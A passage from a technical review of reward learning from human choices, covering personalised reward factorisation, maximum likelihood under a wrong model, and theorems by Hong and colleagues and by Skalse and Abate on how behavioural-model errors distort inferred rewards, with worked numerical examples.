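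The flexible model may predict choices on one website without bias and still be biased about the same people's choices elsewhere, or about what they prefer when they pay attention. The cross-domain tests of economic models showed a related problem, since the flexible algorithms did worst on unfamiliar gambles.

### Personal rewards with a few shared dimensions

A chatbot that adapts to each user has very little data about any one of them. PRISM, a widely used dataset of people's reactions to language models, has fewer than six conversations per person on average. Even a simple reward model can have 4,096 weights, far too many to learn from so few comparisons. Several methods therefore assume that people differ along only a few dimensions:

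r(user, answer) = w₁·φ₁(answer) + … + w_K·φ_K(answer)

Here φ₁ to φ_K are reward functions that all users share, and w₁ to w_K are one user's weights. The method learns the shared functions from all users' choices, then estimates only K numbers for each new user. Suppose φ₁ scores detail and φ₂ scores informality. Answer A scores 2 for detail and 0 for informality, and answer B scores 1 and 2. For a user with weights of 1 and 0, A's reward is 1 higher than B's, so the user prefers A 73% of the time. For a user with weights of 1 and 1, B's reward is 1 higher than A's, so the user prefers A only 27% of the time.

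*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) estimated the weights from 10 to 20 answers per user. In their tests, training a separate model for each user took about 25 times as much data to reach the same performance. Part of the saving came from choosing informative questions, 15 of which were as useful as more than 40 random ones. The researchers also learned the weights of 28 volunteers from 15 comparisons each, then asked them to judge 15 more. The volunteers preferred the personalised answer to GPT-4o's default 67% of the time (95% confidence interval: 57% to 77%).

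Most of the other tests used language models that imitated users. In one dataset, each simulated user had two traits from a list of seven, so the assumption of a few shared dimensions was true by design. The volunteers provide better evidence, but the study compared their personalised answers only with the default, not with answers tailored to a different volunteer. That comparison would have shown how much of the improvement came from tailoring answers to the individual.

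Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, reported even larger savings. Their reported accuracy for new PRISM users was 71% with about 4 comparisons each, compared with 61% for a single reward shared by everybody. Accuracy was reported as 93% to 96% for simulated users with 9 comparisons, and 66% to 67% for people judging summaries with 50. But Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, found a bug in the published code. The code stored preferred answers as ordinary text and rejected ones as lists with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the preferred answer from its punctuation. Correcting the format lowered accuracy in their replication from about 98% to 59%, no better than the reward model they had started from. Private correspondence with Bose, Xiong and colleagues indicated that the bug had affected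 the published accuracies.

Lee, Kweon and colleagues had already failed to reproduce the gain on PRISM. In *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026), they measured 60.0% for LoRe and 60.1% for a single shared reward. LoRe did slightly better than the shared reward on summaries and slightly worse on simulated users. Their method, which also estimates the uncertainty in each user's preferences, scored 61.8% on PRISM. It had a larger advantage over the shared reward on simulated users with very different tastes, scoring 95.3% against 90.4%.

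Eldagla and colleagues then measured the personal part. They split each user's weights into an average shared by all users and a personal deviation, fitted both, and then set the deviations to zero. On Community Alignment, a dataset in which the typical user had supplied 225 comparisons, this changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. For new users, deviations learned from 5 comparisons made predictions about 1.2 points worse than the shared average did, and deviations learned from up to 50 comparisons never made them better. As described at the start of the section, even a few extra parameters do harm if they add more error through variance than they remove by reducing bias.

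The null result could mean that the method misses real personal preferences. To check, Eldagla and colleagues added an artificial disagreement between two groups of users to the PRISM data, and accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. The method can therefore detect a strong disagreement with that much data, but it could still miss a weak one, or one that its fixed representation of the text does not capture. People may also differ a great deal in ways that these comparisons between answers to ordinary prompts hardly reveal.

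### Grammar and scale

Language modelling is the best-known case in which larger models trained on more data outperformed models with more built-in structure. Researchers once built many language programs around explicit grammars, with rules such as "a sentence is a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase". In a probabilistic grammar, each rule has a probability estimated from sentences that linguists have analysed by hand. Grammars save data because a program can apply what it learns about noun phrases wherever they occur.

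The simplest grammars of this kind assume that a phrase's form depends only on its type. Suppose 90% of subjects are pronouns but only 30% of objects are, and the two are equally common. A grammar with a single rule for noun phrases will predict 60% pronouns in both positions, however much text it is trained on. Linguists can fix this by giving subjects and objects separate rules, but each fix adds parameters and still leaves out other dependencies. Models that predicted each word from the previous two were already hard to beat in speech recognition. Neural networks later learned much longer dependencies from raw text, and today's large language models write grammatical sentences without a hand-written grammar.

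Structure could still greatly reduce the data needed. By common estimates, children hear about 100 million words or fewer by their early teens, while large language models train on trillions. Some set of assumptions evidently makes language learnable from far fewer words. But text was available, and developers found it easier to collect more than to find the right assumptions.

Predictions were also easy to check against text, because each document already contains the next word. Comparisons between answers are scarcer than text, because each one takes human time.

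## How a false assumption produces a confident wrong reward

As a reward learner gets more data, its estimate becomes more precise and the uncertainty it reports shrinks towards zero, but the error caused by a false assumption stays the same size.

### Where the estimate settles

Classical maximum likelihood theory assumes that some setting of the model's parameters matches the process that produced the data. White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, asked what happens when no setting does, as Berk and Huber had in the 1960s. The estimate still converges as data grow, but to the parameter value whose predictions are closest to the truth. This "pseudo-true value" may not be the quantity the analyst wants to know.

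"Closest" here refers to the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x)·log[P(x)/Q(x)], summed over all outcomes x

P(x) is the true probability of an outcome and Q(x) is its probability under the model. The divergence is zero if the two always agree and positive otherwise. It measures how fast evidence against the model accumulates. Suppose people choose option A 42% of the time and a model predicts 50%. The divergence is about 0.0129 per choice, so a record of 1,000 choices will typically be nearly 400,000 times as probable under the true frequency as under the model.

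Stanford's lecture notes *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) show in one line why maximum likelihood finds the smallest divergence. As data grow, the average log-likelihood of an observation approaches

Σ P(x)·log Q(x) = Σ P(x)·log P(x) − D(P‖Q)

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the model, so the parameters that maximize the left side also minimize the divergence D. Because D compares only predicted choices with actual choices, nothing in the procedure moves the inferred reward towards the true one.

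Bayesian methods behave the same way. They start from a prior, which is a probability distribution over possible rewards, and update it to a posterior as choices come in. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012) proved in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* that, for a broad class of smooth models, the posterior approaches a bell curve centred on the maximum likelihood estimate, even when the model is wrong. As the number of observations n grows, the curve narrows in proportion to 1/√n and closes in on the pseudo-true value. The prior cannot prevent this, because its influence fades as data accumulate.

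A more flexible model helps only if it can represent the true process. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (2006) showed that the posterior also gathers around the closest available description of that process in models with no fixed number of parameters. A neural network that can represent any reward function is still misspecified if the formula that turns rewards into choices is wrong.

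### What corrected standard errors repair

An analyst who uses a wrong model can also misjudge how precise the estimate is. In an example from Kleijn and van der Vaart, an analyst estimates an average and assumes that each measurement has a standard deviation of 1. Suppose the measurements are 100 ratings of a film, and the true standard deviation is 3. The analyst reports the average with a margin of 0.2 on either side and 95% confidence. The margin should be about 0.6, and intervals as narrow as the analyst's contain the true average only 49% of the time. If the ratings vary less than the analyst assumed, the intervals are too wide.

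The usual correction is called the sandwich estimator. It uses the score, which is the slope of one observation's log-likelihood with respect to the parameter:

corrected variance = variance of the score / (n × (average slope of the score)²)

If the model is right, the variance of the score equals the average slope with its sign reversed, and the formula reduces to the ordinary one. For the film ratings, the score is the rating minus the estimated average, so its variance is 9 and its slope is −1. The formula then gives the correct variance, 9/n. The sandwich estimator works here because the analyst was wrong only about the noise, and the average rating was still a good estimate of what the analyst wanted to measure.

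The sandwich correction does not fix an estimate that is centred in the wrong place. In *On the So-Called “Huber Sandwich Estimator” and “Robust Standard Errors”* (2009), the statistician David Freedman argues that if the model is nearly right, the ordinary standard errors are nearly right too. If the model is badly wrong, he says, the correction gives an accurate margin of error for a number that probably has no useful meaning.

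King and Roberts (2015), in *How Robust Standard Errors Expose Methodological Problems They Do Not Fix*, report that 66% of the articles that used regression in the *American Political Science Review* between 2009 and 2012 gave corrected standard errors, often by default. They recommend a better use of the correction, which is to compare the corrected standard errors with the ordinary ones. A difference proves that some part of the model is wrong, but the absence of a difference is much weaker evidence that the model is right.

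### An option the person missed

Suppose a woman orders lunch from a website that lists two dishes, A and B. When she notices both, she picks A 70% of the time. But A appears below the edge of the screen, and on 40% of visits she misses it and orders B. An analyst who has only her orders assumes she chose between the two dishes every time and fits the Bradley-Terry model.

She notices A on 60% of visits, so she orders it on 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% of them. The reward of A relative to B is the logarithm of the odds:

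true difference = log(0.70/0.30) = 0.85

fitted difference = log(0.42/0.58) = −0.32

The analyst concludes that she prefers B. The standard error of the fitted difference is 1/√(n × 0.42 × 0.58), which gives the following results if A makes up exactly 42% of the orders and the analyst starts with no opinion about which dish she prefers:

| Orders | Standard error | 95% interval for the difference | Posterior probability that she prefers A |
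|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.20 | −0.72 to 0.07 | 6% |
| 1,000 | 0.064 | −0.45 to −0.20 | about 1 in 4 million |
| 10,000 | 0.020 | −0.36 to −0.28 | practically zero |

The estimate is 1.17 too low in every row, which is about 6 standard errors with 100 orders and 58 with 10,000. The analyst understates her uncertainty least when she has the least data, because the first interval at least allows for a slight preference for A.

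No test of fit on these orders can reveal the mistake. The fitted model predicts that A will make up 42% of orders, which matches the observed share, so the divergence is zero. It will predict next month's orders equally well if the page stays the same. King and Roberts recommend comparing the corrected and ordinary standard errors, but this doesn't reveal the mistake either, because the two are the same for a single yes-or-no frequency.

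The size of the error depends on how much she likes A. Even if she ordered A every time she noticed it, A would make up only 60% of orders, and the fitted difference would be 0.41, the strongest preference for A the analyst could infer. With her actual tastes, the fitted preference has the wrong sign whenever she misses A on more than two visits in seven.

The analyst could add the chance of missing A to the model as an unknown. Many combinations then fit the orders perfectly:

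| Chance of missing A | How often she picks A on noticing it | Reward of A relative to B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 42% | −0.32 |
| 20% | 52.5% | 0.10 |
| 40% | 70% | 0.85 |
| 50% | 84% | 1.66 |

The posterior for the wider model would stay spread over all of these rewards, no matter how many orders came in. That spread is correct because the orders can't distinguish between them, though a record of how far she scrolled could.

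Other choices can sometimes expose the false assumption. Suppose the site adds a dish C, which she always notices and values 1 unit less than B. She picks B over C 73% of the time. She would pick A over C 86% of the time if she always noticed A, but she misses A on 40% of visits, so she picks it over C only 52% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the 42% for A over B and the 73% for B over C imply that she should pick A over C 66% of the time. No set of three rewards fits all three frequencies, and the maximum likelihood fit misses each by nearly 5 percentage points. With 1,000 orders of each kind, a standard test would almost certainly detect the misfit, but with 100 it would fail to more often than not. Even when the test detects the misfit, it doesn't identify the cause, and the fitted rewards still rank A below B.

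### A task left until the last day

A missed option is a mistake about which actions the person could take. Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay that builds on Steinhardt's earlier post about hidden variables, also describe mistakes about what people know and about their long-term plans. For example, if someone walks to a café, not knowing that it has closed, an algorithm that assumes people know everything relevant might infer that he likes going for walks.

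In the main example, Alice has 9 days to write a paper. Writing it takes 1 unit of effort, and finishing earns a reward R, less a tiny amount for each day she delays. A perfectly rational Alice would write the paper on the first day if R were clearly more than 1, and otherwise never. The real Alice waits until the ninth day, as people often do with tasks that matter to them.

Psychologists and economists often explain such delays by hyperbolic discounting, under which a payoff d days away counts for only

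1/(1 + k·d)

of its full value, where k measures how strongly the person discounts. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, point out that someone who discounts in this way may take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. When the thirtieth day comes, they change their mind.

The same formula can produce Alice's delay. Let R = 2.5, so that the reward is always two and a half times the effort, let the reward arrive the day after she does the work, and let k = 1. Working today is worth −1 + 2.5/2 = 0.25. Working tomorrow is worth −1/2 + 2.5/3 = 0.33, so she plans to do it tomorrow. The next day the values are the same, and she puts it off again. On the ninth day she can no longer put it off, and since 0.25 is better than nothing, she writes the paper.

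Steinhardt and Evans simulated two models that inferred R from Alice's behavior day by day. Both started with a prior over R. The narrower model assumed that she acts optimally apart from random noise, and estimated the amount of noise along with R. The wider model also allowed for hyperbolic discounting and estimated how strongly she discounts. After Alice had waited six days, the narrower model assigned a very high probability to R being too low to make the work worthwhile, meaning that she did not care about the paper. The wider model never assigned this a high probability.

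When Alice finished on the ninth day, the narrower model's estimate of R jumped back to roughly its starting value. An optimal agent would never wait eight days and then do the work, so the model could explain her behaviour only by assuming a lot of noise, and noisy behaviour reveals little about R. The wider model could explain both the delay and the finish, so it could still use her earlier behaviour as evidence about R. Steinhardt and Evans note that the gap between the models would grow with a longer deadline.

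A miniature version with made-up probabilities shows how this happens. Suppose the narrower model allows for three kinds of person and gives each a probability of one third:

- one who doesn't care, and waits each day with probability 99.99%
- one who cares, and works each day with probability 99.99%
- one who acts at random, and is as likely to care as not

The wider model gives half of the second person's share to a procrastinator, who cares but waits with probability 99.99% until the last day and then works with the same probability. Applying Bayes' rule gives the chance that Alice cares:

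| | Narrower model | Wider model |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 50% |
| After six days of waiting | 0.8% | 34% |
| After she works on the ninth day | 48% | 99.8% |

The narrower model becomes so confident because it treats one habit as six separate pieces of evidence. Its mistake would do the most harm before the end, since an assistant using the model on the sixth day might cancel Alice's reminders. The model recovers on the ninth day only because she finishes. If she had a tenth thing to do and missed the deadline, the model would stay confident in the wrong reward.

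Evans and colleagues found that allowing for temptation can reverse an inferred preference. In one of their simulations, an agent ate at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. A model without time inconsistency inferred that the agent preferred doughnuts. Their model gave a 59% probability that the agent preferred the café, because the agent's routes fitted someone who sets out for the café but gives in when a doughnut shop is close. But 59% is barely better than even odds, and the figure rose when they lowered the prior probability of high noise.

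### When the wider model is also wrong

The wider model of Alice also assumes that writing the paper is equally burdensome every day. If the burden varies, waiting may be sensible, because tomorrow may be less busy. Heidhues and Strack (2021), in *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*, examined how much an analyst can learn about procrastination when the payoff from doing a task changes from day to day. They used a simpler form of discounting, in which a person multiplies the value of all payoffs after today by a present-bias factor. A factor of 1 means no bias, and lower factors mean more bias.

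In Heidhues and Strack's model, a person becomes more likely to do a task as its deadline approaches, whatever their present-bias factor. Heidhues and Strack also proved that any such rising pattern fits any present-bias factor, given a suitable distribution of daily payoffs. This holds both for people who foresee their own bias perfectly and for people who don't foresee it at all. So if an analyst gets a definite present-bias factor from completion times alone, that result comes from the payoff distribution they assumed.

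In one example, the person has five days and no present bias. The daily payoffs are uniformly distributed, so every value in a range is equally likely. The analyst has unlimited data and knows the payoffs' true mean and standard deviation, but assumes the wrong shape for their distribution. The table shows the estimates for an analyst who also assumes that people don't foresee their bias. The last column gives the divergence from the truth per person observed.

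| Assumed shape of the payoffs | Estimated present-bias factor | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform (true) | 1.00 | 0 |
| Normal | 0.82 | 0.00001 |
| Logistic | 0.76 | 0.00002 |
| Laplace | 0.63 | 0.00016 |
| Extreme value | 0.56 | 0.00441 |

With records of 1,000 people, an analyst would probably notice that the extreme-value model fits badly. Even with 10,000, the normal and logistic models would be almost impossible to distinguish from the true model. The logistic model is a natural choice for a reward learner because Boltzmann rationality implies it for a choice between two options. An assistant that relied on the logistic model would treat a patient person as a procrastinator, and might press her to start at once when she was waiting for a free afternoon.

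Heidhues and Strack also describe a variant in which the person really is present-biased, with a factor of 0.9. As the data covers more days, the analyst's estimates eventually move further from the truth.

Richer data of the same kind may not help much. In *A Note on the Identification of Present Bias and Forgetting*, Heffetz, O'Donoghue and Schneider (2023) simulated people who faced three successive deadlines for a task like paying a parking ticket, with a new penalty for missing each one. People with no present bias and effort costs ranging up to about 1,500 behaved almost exactly like people with a present-bias factor of 0.8 and effort costs ranging up to about 1,100. A different kind of data is more promising. Heidhues and Strack show that an analyst who also knows what people would pay each day to keep their options open can begin to separate impatience from sensible waiting. In their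 example, five days of such data revealed almost nothing, but twenty days gave a tight estimate of the present-bias factor if the analyst already knew how the person discounts the long run.

### Ninety-nine days of boring work

Steinhardt and Evans explain why predictive accuracy is a weak guide for choosing between two models of a person's reward. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring tasks predicts her actions correctly on 99 of the 100 days. A model with the correct goal could be right every day, but if small errors about how she pursues the goal make it wrong on just two days, it scores 98%, which is lower than the score of a model that is completely wrong about what she values.

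Plain accuracy is a crude score, since it counts day 100 the same as any other. The log score, which adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that a model gave to what happened, penalises a confident mistake more heavily. The enjoyment model does best by giving the boring task a probability of 99% each day, which earns

99 × log(0.99) + log(0.01) = −5.6

The goal model beats this if it gives each day's action a probability of at least 94.6%. Its predictions of her daily routine can therefore be somewhat less precise than under plain accuracy, but not much. People skip days because they are ill or tired, and a goal model that predicts such days badly could still do worse.

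Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that real behaviour is much richer than this. Somebody studying for an exam reads certain chapters, does practice questions and skips what the exam won't cover, so a model that accounts for the exam should predict these details better than one that assumes a love of textbooks. They call this objection reasonable, but reply that researchers once expected grammars to improve predictions in language modelling too, and simpler word-by-word models got better log scores. Sentences in which grammatical structure mattered were too rare to make up for the grammars' other errors.

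The later success of neural networks weakens that reply somewhat, because it showed that models could gain from grammatical structure given enough data. A network trained to predict a student's behaviour might likewise learn to predict the exam, but its developers would still have to work out which part of the network, if any, represented what she wanted.

The wrong model fails visibly once circumstances change. If a shortcut to the goal becomes available on day 50, the enjoyment model predicts that she will carry on with the boring work, but she will take the shortcut. Steinhardt and Evans suggest concentrating on the predictions most closely tied to the reward. Her response to a shortcut is a good example, since the two models make different predictions for a whole course of action instead of just for a single day.

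Some false rewards would pass even that test. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a perfectly effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks or expects to relapse. A model that assumes Bob values smoking would correctly predict his behavior in a wide range of circumstances, including untested ones. Most people would still not want an assistant to offer him cigarettes. Several researchers have proposed giving more weight to choices people make after long thought, expert advice or a trial period. That could help with Bob, but it adds the assumption that reflection brings people's choices closer to their values.

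## How far a small modelling error can move the reward

Models of human behaviour will never be perfect, so reward learning has to work with imperfect ones. Skalse and Abate ask whether a mostly accurate behavioural model is enough to learn a mostly accurate reward, or whether a slight error in the model can ruin the result. Some theorems seem to support the first answer and others the second. The theorems differ mainly in how they measure error in the reward and which rewards they allow.

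### A person built to mislead the learner

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) starts with a negative result. The paper describes the reward by a list of parameters θ and uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence to compare the person's true policy with the one the learner assumes. For this result, it takes the largest divergence over all states and all possible rewards, so two policies count as close only if they are close everywhere.

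They proved that even this closeness doesn't guarantee an accurate reward estimate when actions are continuous, like the angle of a steering wheel. For any assumed model, any data and any divergence ε above zero, some true policy lies within ε of the assumed one and makes the observed actions its most probable ones, yet the true reward is far from the learner's estimate. The theorem states that the squared error exceeds half the squared width of the parameter space. That can't hold in every case, because if θ runs from 0 to 1 and the estimate is 0.5, the squared error is at most 0.25, while the theorem requires more than 0.5. The construction does support an error of at least half the width, or a squared error of at least a quarter of the squared width, which is still very large.

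Their example is a person who picks a number a between 0 and 1 and receives the reward

r(a) = a^θ × (1 − a)^(1−θ)

A person with θ near 1 likes high numbers, and a person with θ near 0 likes low ones. Suppose the learner assumes Boltzmann rationality, sees someone pick 0.99 once, and infers that θ is near 1. In fact this person's θ is below 0.001, and people with θ that low are a billion times as likely to pick a number in a tiny window around 0.99 as Boltzmann rationality implies. A learner who knew this would infer that θ is near 0. If the window is a trillionth wide, such a person lands in it about once in 1,700 choices, so the divergence from Boltzmann rationality is only about 0.012, and a narrower window would make it even smaller.

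The construction depends on choosing the data first and then inventing a person to fit it. The person in the example would rarely produce that data, since two successive picks would both land in the window only about once in 3 million tries. The construction also depends on continuous actions. On a menu with two dishes, making the unpopular dish the more popular one would noticeably change the divergence. Hong and colleagues call the construction adversarial and think it unlikely to arise in practice.

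### When the error stays in proportion

Hong and colleagues' positive result requires the policies to be strongly log-concave in the reward parameters. This means that the logarithm of an action's probability, plotted against a reward parameter, must bend downwards everywhere at a rate of at least c, so it has at most one peak and never becomes straight. In their example, raising the reward of chocolate should never make someone who prefers chocolate switch to vanilla.

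Under this condition,

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × D

where D is the divergence between true and assumed behaviour at the true reward, averaged over the states the person visits. With unlimited data, the reason is short. At the true reward, the assumed model's average log-likelihood is D below the best that any model could achieve. Fitting a different reward can therefore gain at most D. But the curve bends at a rate of at least c, so a fitted reward at distance d from the true one must gain at least (c/2)d². Hence d² is at most 2D/c.

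This version of the argument requires only the assumed model to be log-concave, which a developer can check. Hong and colleagues assume that the true policy is log-concave too. Their theorem applies to finite data, but they compare the estimate with what the correct model would have inferred from the same data, so ordinary sampling error is additional.

The woman who missed dish A on 40% of her visits has a true reward difference of 0.85. The Bradley-Terry model therefore predicts that she orders A 70% of the time, but she orders it 42% of the time, so D is 0.168. If reward differences lie between −2 and 2, c is about 0.105, and the bound limits the squared error to 3.2 and the error to 1.8. The actual error was 1.17, which is within the bound but large enough to reverse her inferred preference. The bound guarantees the right sign only if D is below about 0.038, which means that she misses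 A on fewer than about 18% of visits. If reward differences could run from −5 to 5, c would fall to 0.0066, because the Bradley-Terry curve flattens when preferences are strong, and the bound on the squared error would rise to about 50.

Realistic models can violate the condition altogether. Hong and colleagues describe a person in the centre of a 3-by-3 grid who goes up with probability proportional to

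exp(max(θ, 10 − θ))

If going up leads to a choice of two prizes, worth θ and 10 − θ, and another direction leads to a prize worth 6, then going up is the best move when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Seeing a person go up supports θ = 1 and θ = 9 equally, so a tiny error in the model could shift the estimate from one to the other. Making a model more realistic can also break the condition and lose the guarantee. The correction that Christiano and colleagues made for raters who answer at random 10% of the time does this once the reward difference exceeds about 1.5, because the chance of choosing the worse clip levels off towards 5% instead of continuing to fall.

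Hong and colleagues also bounded the divergence that particular biases can cause. If the person's discount factor is γ* and the learner assumes γ̃, then

D ≤ 2 × number of actions × largest reward × |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*))

With five actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, the right-hand side is about 167. A divergence of 5 would mean that the person's typical choice is about 150 times as probable under the true policy as under the assumed one, so a limit of 167 rules out almost nothing. The bound for people with false beliefs about the effects of their actions has a similar denominator and the same weakness.

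### Tests in grids and on the moon

Experiments by Hong and colleagues gave more encouraging results than these bounds. In three small grid mazes, a simulated person could head for a goal past squares of lava or stop at a waypoint worth 1. The learner had to infer the value of the goal, which was 3, knowing that it lay between 1 and 4. Some simulated people underestimated the 30% chance of slipping and headed too boldly for the goal. Others gave too little weight to the future and settled for the waypoint. In all three mazes, small divergences came with small errors in the inferred reward. The divergence also predicted the reward error better than the size of the bias, which mattered much more in one maze than in the others.

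The same pattern appeared in Lunar Lander, a game where the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The learner had to infer the pad's horizontal position from how simulated pilots flew, when those pilots misjudged their engines or had not finished learning.

Ten people then played a version with simpler controls. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues pooled the recordings, trained a policy to imitate them, and treated it as the true human policy. They gave the learner a series of behavioural models that mixed this policy with a near-optimal one. As the human share of the mixture grew, the divergence and the error in the inferred position both fell.

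This is a fairly easy test because the learner had only one number to infer, and each model in the series lay on a direct path to the right answer. A psychologist who corrects one bias at a time has no such path. If a person is both overconfident and impatient, the two biases may partly cancel out, and correcting only one could make the inferred reward less accurate.

Hong and colleagues also assumed that the data single out one reward, and they measured errors in the reward's parameters instead of the losses from acting on the inferred reward. They point out that a small disagreement between rewards could always cause a large loss in some new environment, so nobody can bound those losses without knowing where the reward will be used.

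### Which wrong models still give the right answer

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dropped the assumption that the data single out one reward. Their learner has seen enough behaviour to know the person's policy exactly. The true reward R* produces that policy through the true behavioural model g, and the learner, who assumes a model f, settles on some reward R that satisfies

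f(R) = g(R*)

Skalse and Abate call f robust to g if every such R is equivalent to R*, whatever R* is. They also require that g never produces a policy that f treats as impossible, and that f gives an equivalent reward when f is correct. They use two standards of equivalence. The weaker requires the two rewards to have the same best policies in the given environment, and the stronger requires them to rank all policies in the same order. The stronger standard matters to a developer whose training may stop short of the best policy.

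They applied these standards to the three usual behavioural models: optimality, Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy. The last assumes that people maximise their reward plus a bonus for keeping their choices random. This gives the Boltzmann formula for a single choice, but over several steps it can favour a route with many mediocre continuations over a route with a single good one.

| Learner's model | Errors that leave the best policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
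|---|---|---|
| Optimality | none | none, and the ranking can be wrong even when the model is right |
| Boltzmann rationality | any, if the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | a wrong rationality parameter β |
| Maximum causal entropy | some, but they have no simple description | a wrong weight on the bonus for randomness |

The Boltzmann model does well by the weaker standard. Suppose three options are worth 2, 1 and 0, and a person picks the best one 80% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. With β = 1, the learner correctly identifies the favourite, inferring that it is worth about 2.1 more than either of the others, but wrongly values the other two equally. The woman who missed dish A is outside even this tolerance, because she ordered her favourite less than half the time.

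### A slightly wrong discount factor or map

None of the three models tolerates any error in the discount factor or in the transition model, which gives the probability of each outcome of an action. Skalse and Abate proved that the discount factor must be exactly right for any behavioural model in which reward shaping leaves behaviour unchanged, unless actions have no effect on what happens next.

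Suppose a person can walk straight to a gate, for a reward of 0, or reach it through a garden. The person gets 1 for entering the garden and has a discount factor of 0.99, but the learner assumes 0.98. These two rewards look the same to the learner:

| Reward for entering the garden | Reward for leaving it | Total with a discount factor of 0.98 | Total with a discount factor of 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
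| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 197 | −200 | 1 | −1 |

Both predict that the person enters the garden 73% of the time, so the learner may choose the false one. An assistant that plans with the person's real discount factor will then avoid the garden. A learner that assumes a more accurate discount factor, 0.989, could make the same mistake with rewards of 1,979 and −2,000.

A wrong transition model causes the same kind of ambiguity as the bus that was sometimes late. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes a grid with a slippery floor, where someone who tries to step right moves straight right, up and right, or down and right with equal probability. On this floor, a reward of 1 for each of these moves has the same average as a reward of −1 for moving straight right and 2 for moving diagonally. A learner who wrongly believes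 the floor is slippery may therefore conclude that the person dislikes moving straight right, even though they keep choosing to do it.

In 2023, Skalse and Abate presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would at least give a nearly correct ranking of policies. A year later, they showed that it need not. They used a distance called STARC, which compares two rewards in three steps:

- replace each reward with the smallest one that differs from it only by shaping, or by moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average
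- rescale both to length 1
- take half the distance between them

A distance of 0 means the two rewards rank all policies in the same order, and 1 means they rank them in opposite orders. Unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart. Skalse and Abate proved that an error in the discount factor or the transition model, however small, can leave the learner with a reward about as far from the true one as an unrelated reward.

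They also proved that for any model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward, two people can behave almost identically yet rank policies in nearly opposite orders. Under the Bradley-Terry model, someone who values tea 0.01 above coffee chooses tea 50.25% of the time, and someone who values it 0.01 below chooses it 49.75% of the time. Ignoring people who care so little does not remove the problem, because a reward function can contain large amounts that cancel out, like the 197 and −200 in the garden, and leave only a tiny preference between policies.

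### Why the two sets of theorems disagree

Hong and colleagues concluded that better models of people will yield better rewards. Skalse and Abate concluded that guaranteeing accurate inferences about real people may be prohibitively difficult. Part of the disagreement comes from how they measure distance, as two simple errors about a choice between tea and coffee show:

| True difference in reward | Inferred difference | Error in the parameter | STARC distance |
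|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.02 | 1 |

A learner makes the error in the top row if it assumes β = 1 for a person whose β is 2. The inferred reward is twice as large as it should be, but an assistant that maximises it still serves tea. The parameter error in the bottom row is tiny, but it leads the assistant to serve the wrong drink. How much each error matters depends on how the reward is used. If one person must give up tea so that another can have coffee, the size of each preference matters, and STARC doesn't measure it. If the assistant serves one person who hardly minds either way, the wrong drink does almost no harm, and the parameter error is a better guide to that harm.

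The other part is curvature, which is how sharply the fit worsens as the reward changes. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) used it in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* to measure how much information each environment provides about a reward. Shaping a reward does not change the fit, so the curvature in that direction is zero. If the learner considers every possible reward function, c is therefore 0, and the bound by Hong and colleagues, which divides by c, does not apply. Skalse and Abate found their worst cases in these flat directions. Their 2024 paper also criticises strong log-concavity as an opaque condition that Hong and colleagues left mostly unexamined.

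Villin and colleagues proved a positive result about performance by making stronger assumptions. In their setting, the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and the learner watches the person in several environments whose transition models it knows. The person may be slightly irrational, provided that they act in every environment like a rational agent with the same slightly different reward. The gap between a policy trained on the learned reward and the best policy then has two parts, one that shrinks with more demonstrations and one that is proportional to the person's own shortfall and remains however much data is collected. If the person differs from the learner's assumptions only in how randomly they act, the upper limit on their shortfall grows with the square of the mismatch, so it is four times as high for a 20% mismatch as for a 10% one. Someone with a different discount factor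 would usually seem to have a different reward in each environment, so this guarantee would not cover them.

*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) gives a related bound for a learner that cannot observe the state directly and has an imperfect model of the environment. With a suitably tuned penalty on parameter size, the bias shrinks with the square root of the error in the learner's beliefs about the state, so reducing that error by a factor of 100 would reduce the bias by a factor of 10.

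### What a designer can rely on

The result by Hong and colleagues is useful to a designer who wants to estimate a few parameters, such as the values of time and money, and has data that determine them well. The designer can calculate c for the assumed model and see how small the divergence must be for the estimates to be useful. Nobody can measure the divergence at the true reward directly, but simulating plausible biases can show how large it might be. If the bound is wider than the range of plausible rewards, the theorem gives no useful guarantee, although the actual error may still be small.

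The theorems by Skalse and Abate imply that a better estimate of the discount factor cannot guarantee a better reward if the reward can take any form. But these are worst-case results, in which a single bad pair of rewards makes a model count as not robust. They do not measure how often a learner would choose a bad reward. In the garden, a learner that preferred small rewards would choose 1 and 0 over 197 and −200. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards could remove some of their negative results. For example, if only one step in the environment can carry a reward, the discount factor no longer affects which policies are best.

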